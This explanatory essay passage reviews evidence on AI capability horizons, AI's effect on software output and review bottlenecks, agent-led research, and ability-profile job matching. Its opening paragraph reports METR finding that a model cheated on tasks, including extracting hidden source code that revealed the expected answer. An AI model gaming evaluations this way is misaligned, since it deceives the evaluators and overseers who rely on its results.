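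Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts, so no single figure is reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

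Even a precise horizon would not translate directly into hours of an employee's work. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, as a new employee would. If a repair takes a contractor four hours but someone who knows the program well only 30 minutes, METR would count it as a four-hour task, although a system that did it would save the firm only half an hour. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did worse on messier tasks.

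Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research tasks. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon for its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts predict. This is a good argument against reading METR's chart as a forecast for whole jobs. It is a weaker argument against the measurements themselves, because METR has never claimed that a model with an eight-hour horizon can replace eight hours of an experienced person's work.

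### More code than finished software

Software development is the easiest kind of work to observe, because developers record every change they make. In June 2025, the technical head of the company that He and colleagues studied told staff to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was defined as the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other people normally review before merging it into the main version.

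The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which would explain only part of the increase. Other methods gave smaller effects, some of them hard to distinguish from chance.

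The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company was an unusually good place for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew only 1.7-fold. Much of the gain may therefore have depended on buying a lot more computation.

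*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing programs. It measured the effect of AI at several stages, from lines of code to releases, which are finished versions for users. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together. The table shows the increases about five to seven months after developers adopted an AI tool.

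| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Including agents that work without supervision, the total increase in commits is 180%, compared with 30% for releases. That comparison is slightly unfair because those agents can't publish releases themselves and the study doesn't measure their effect on releases. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, still much larger than the 30% for releases. Releases may also contain more features than before, so 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more software.

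The two studies support different explanations for why the benefits grew over time. In the company's records, developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, which suggests that they were learning to work with the tools. But productive developers also use the tools more, so higher productivity could be causing the heavier use. Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gains declined at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Developers who adopted an autocomplete tool in 2022, when its model stayed the same for months, showed no such rise. This suggests that the later gains came from better model weights rather than practice, although the software around Claude may have improved at the same time.

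### Missing experience, human review or lack of demand

AI systems may produce more code than finished software because they lack experience of the organisation, because people can't review the work fast enough, or because nobody wants more software. These explanations predict different things, so the records can partly test them.

If missing experience is the problem, AI should help least with old programs, which often depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. He and colleagues found that starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. However, the company's oldest code is in Ruby, while the newer projects use languages such as TypeScript and Python, so the models may have learned better patterns for the newer technology. To separate these explanations, the company could give the system a written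 history of the old code and see whether the gap narrows.

A shortage of reviewers should make work pile up after developers have written it, and the company's records clearly show this. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The company partly avoided the bottleneck by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but this measure would miss faults that appear months later.

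Other organisations show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for those written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active contributors probably account for most of it.

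Code review can't explain the whole loss, because some of it occurs before review. In the GitHub data, agents raised lines of code by 741% but pull requests by only 65%, and reviewers see most code only after someone opens a pull request. Part of that gap may come from wordy code, but the rest probably reflects other human work, such as deciding what to build and testing whether it does what it should. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage, so more of one does little without more of the other. If a change takes three days to write and two to test, review and release, a system that writes it instantly can raise output to at most 2.5 times its previous level.

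Lack of demand shows up later, when software reaches its users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the combined use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't grow. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people don't have time to discover them. Weak demand explains unused apps better than unreleased code, though some developers may not finish a program that nobody wants.

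The evidence is strongest for human stages such as review, because researchers can see work accumulating there. Missing experience may matter most for old programs and for procedures that depend on inside knowledge. Demirer makes a similar exception in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about the GitHub study, where he says that AI tools can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

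### Research by AI agents

Research requires judging whether a result is worth having, which is harder to automate than testing whether a program runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

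Two papers are far too few to show how often agents would fail, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the agents did good engineering but had their results rejected, which suggests that they lacked something other than technical knowledge. They may have been unable to apply what they knew to an open-ended question, or lacked the experience from which researchers learn what will convince their colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by giving the agents the notes and failed attempts that led to the original papers and seeing whether the authors then accepted the results.

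Anthropic reports much more success with its own research, saying that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part. Anthropic also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

These findings are compatible. If the 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic's staff could complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments need chips.

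A later investigation found a larger effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and published its conclusions on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be above or below double. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post whose title refers to AI systems improving themselves, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

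Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the measure may exaggerate the improvement, since it covers tasks with easily checked answers. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The estimate may be accurate even though the papers were rejected, because models can improve quickly at well-defined tasks while still doing poorly at open-ended ones.

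A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign credit even for a single discovery. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's findings supplied the central idea, Claude used knowledge that someone else had discovered. That could still be valuable, since connecting one group's results with another problem is part of science, but it would be a different achievement from finding the system independently. Complete records of what the group shared and what Claude had access to during the work would help settle the question. Researchers could also give the same model the original data without the Copenhagen findings. If it repeatedly identified the system, and nothing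 about the discovery was in its training data, the findings weren't essential.

### Matching ability profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to use a profile of an AI system's abilities to predict which jobs would suit it. They tested six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 benchmark questions. Two language models, one of them among the six tested, had rated how much each question demands of eight abilities, such as knowledge, language, social understanding and planning. This method, which extends ADeLe, gives each tested model a score for each ability.

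They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points:

$$\log S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

Here $S$ is suitability, $w_k$ is the weight of ability $k$, and $c_k$ is the model's score for it on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an activity depends 60% on planning and 40% on language. A model that scores 2 for planning and 5 for language gets 3.2, while one that scores 4 for both gets 4.0.

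Five of the six models scored highest on knowledge. The best models stood out mainly in planning and in combining and controlling information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, compared with 2.37 for the next best model. Of the four ingredients, the models were similar in learned pattern recognition and differed more in the use of knowledge. Employees gave knowledge, language and planning a lot of weight in nearly every activity, so Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for all 18.

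Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict success at work. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves. When they compared two of these systems, the method identified the more suitable one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they used the same assumptions to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, and "more suitable" meant only a higher score on their own formula. The test shows that the calculation can recover the abilities they put in, but not that real models succeed or fail for those reasons.

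The scores also leave out much of what determines success in a job. Employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work requires, so even the top-ranked model might be unable to do the job. Prunty and colleagues also tested the models mostly on written questions, without the memory and tools that a workplace harness can add. They therefore recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try first, then running a trial to find out whether the system can do them.
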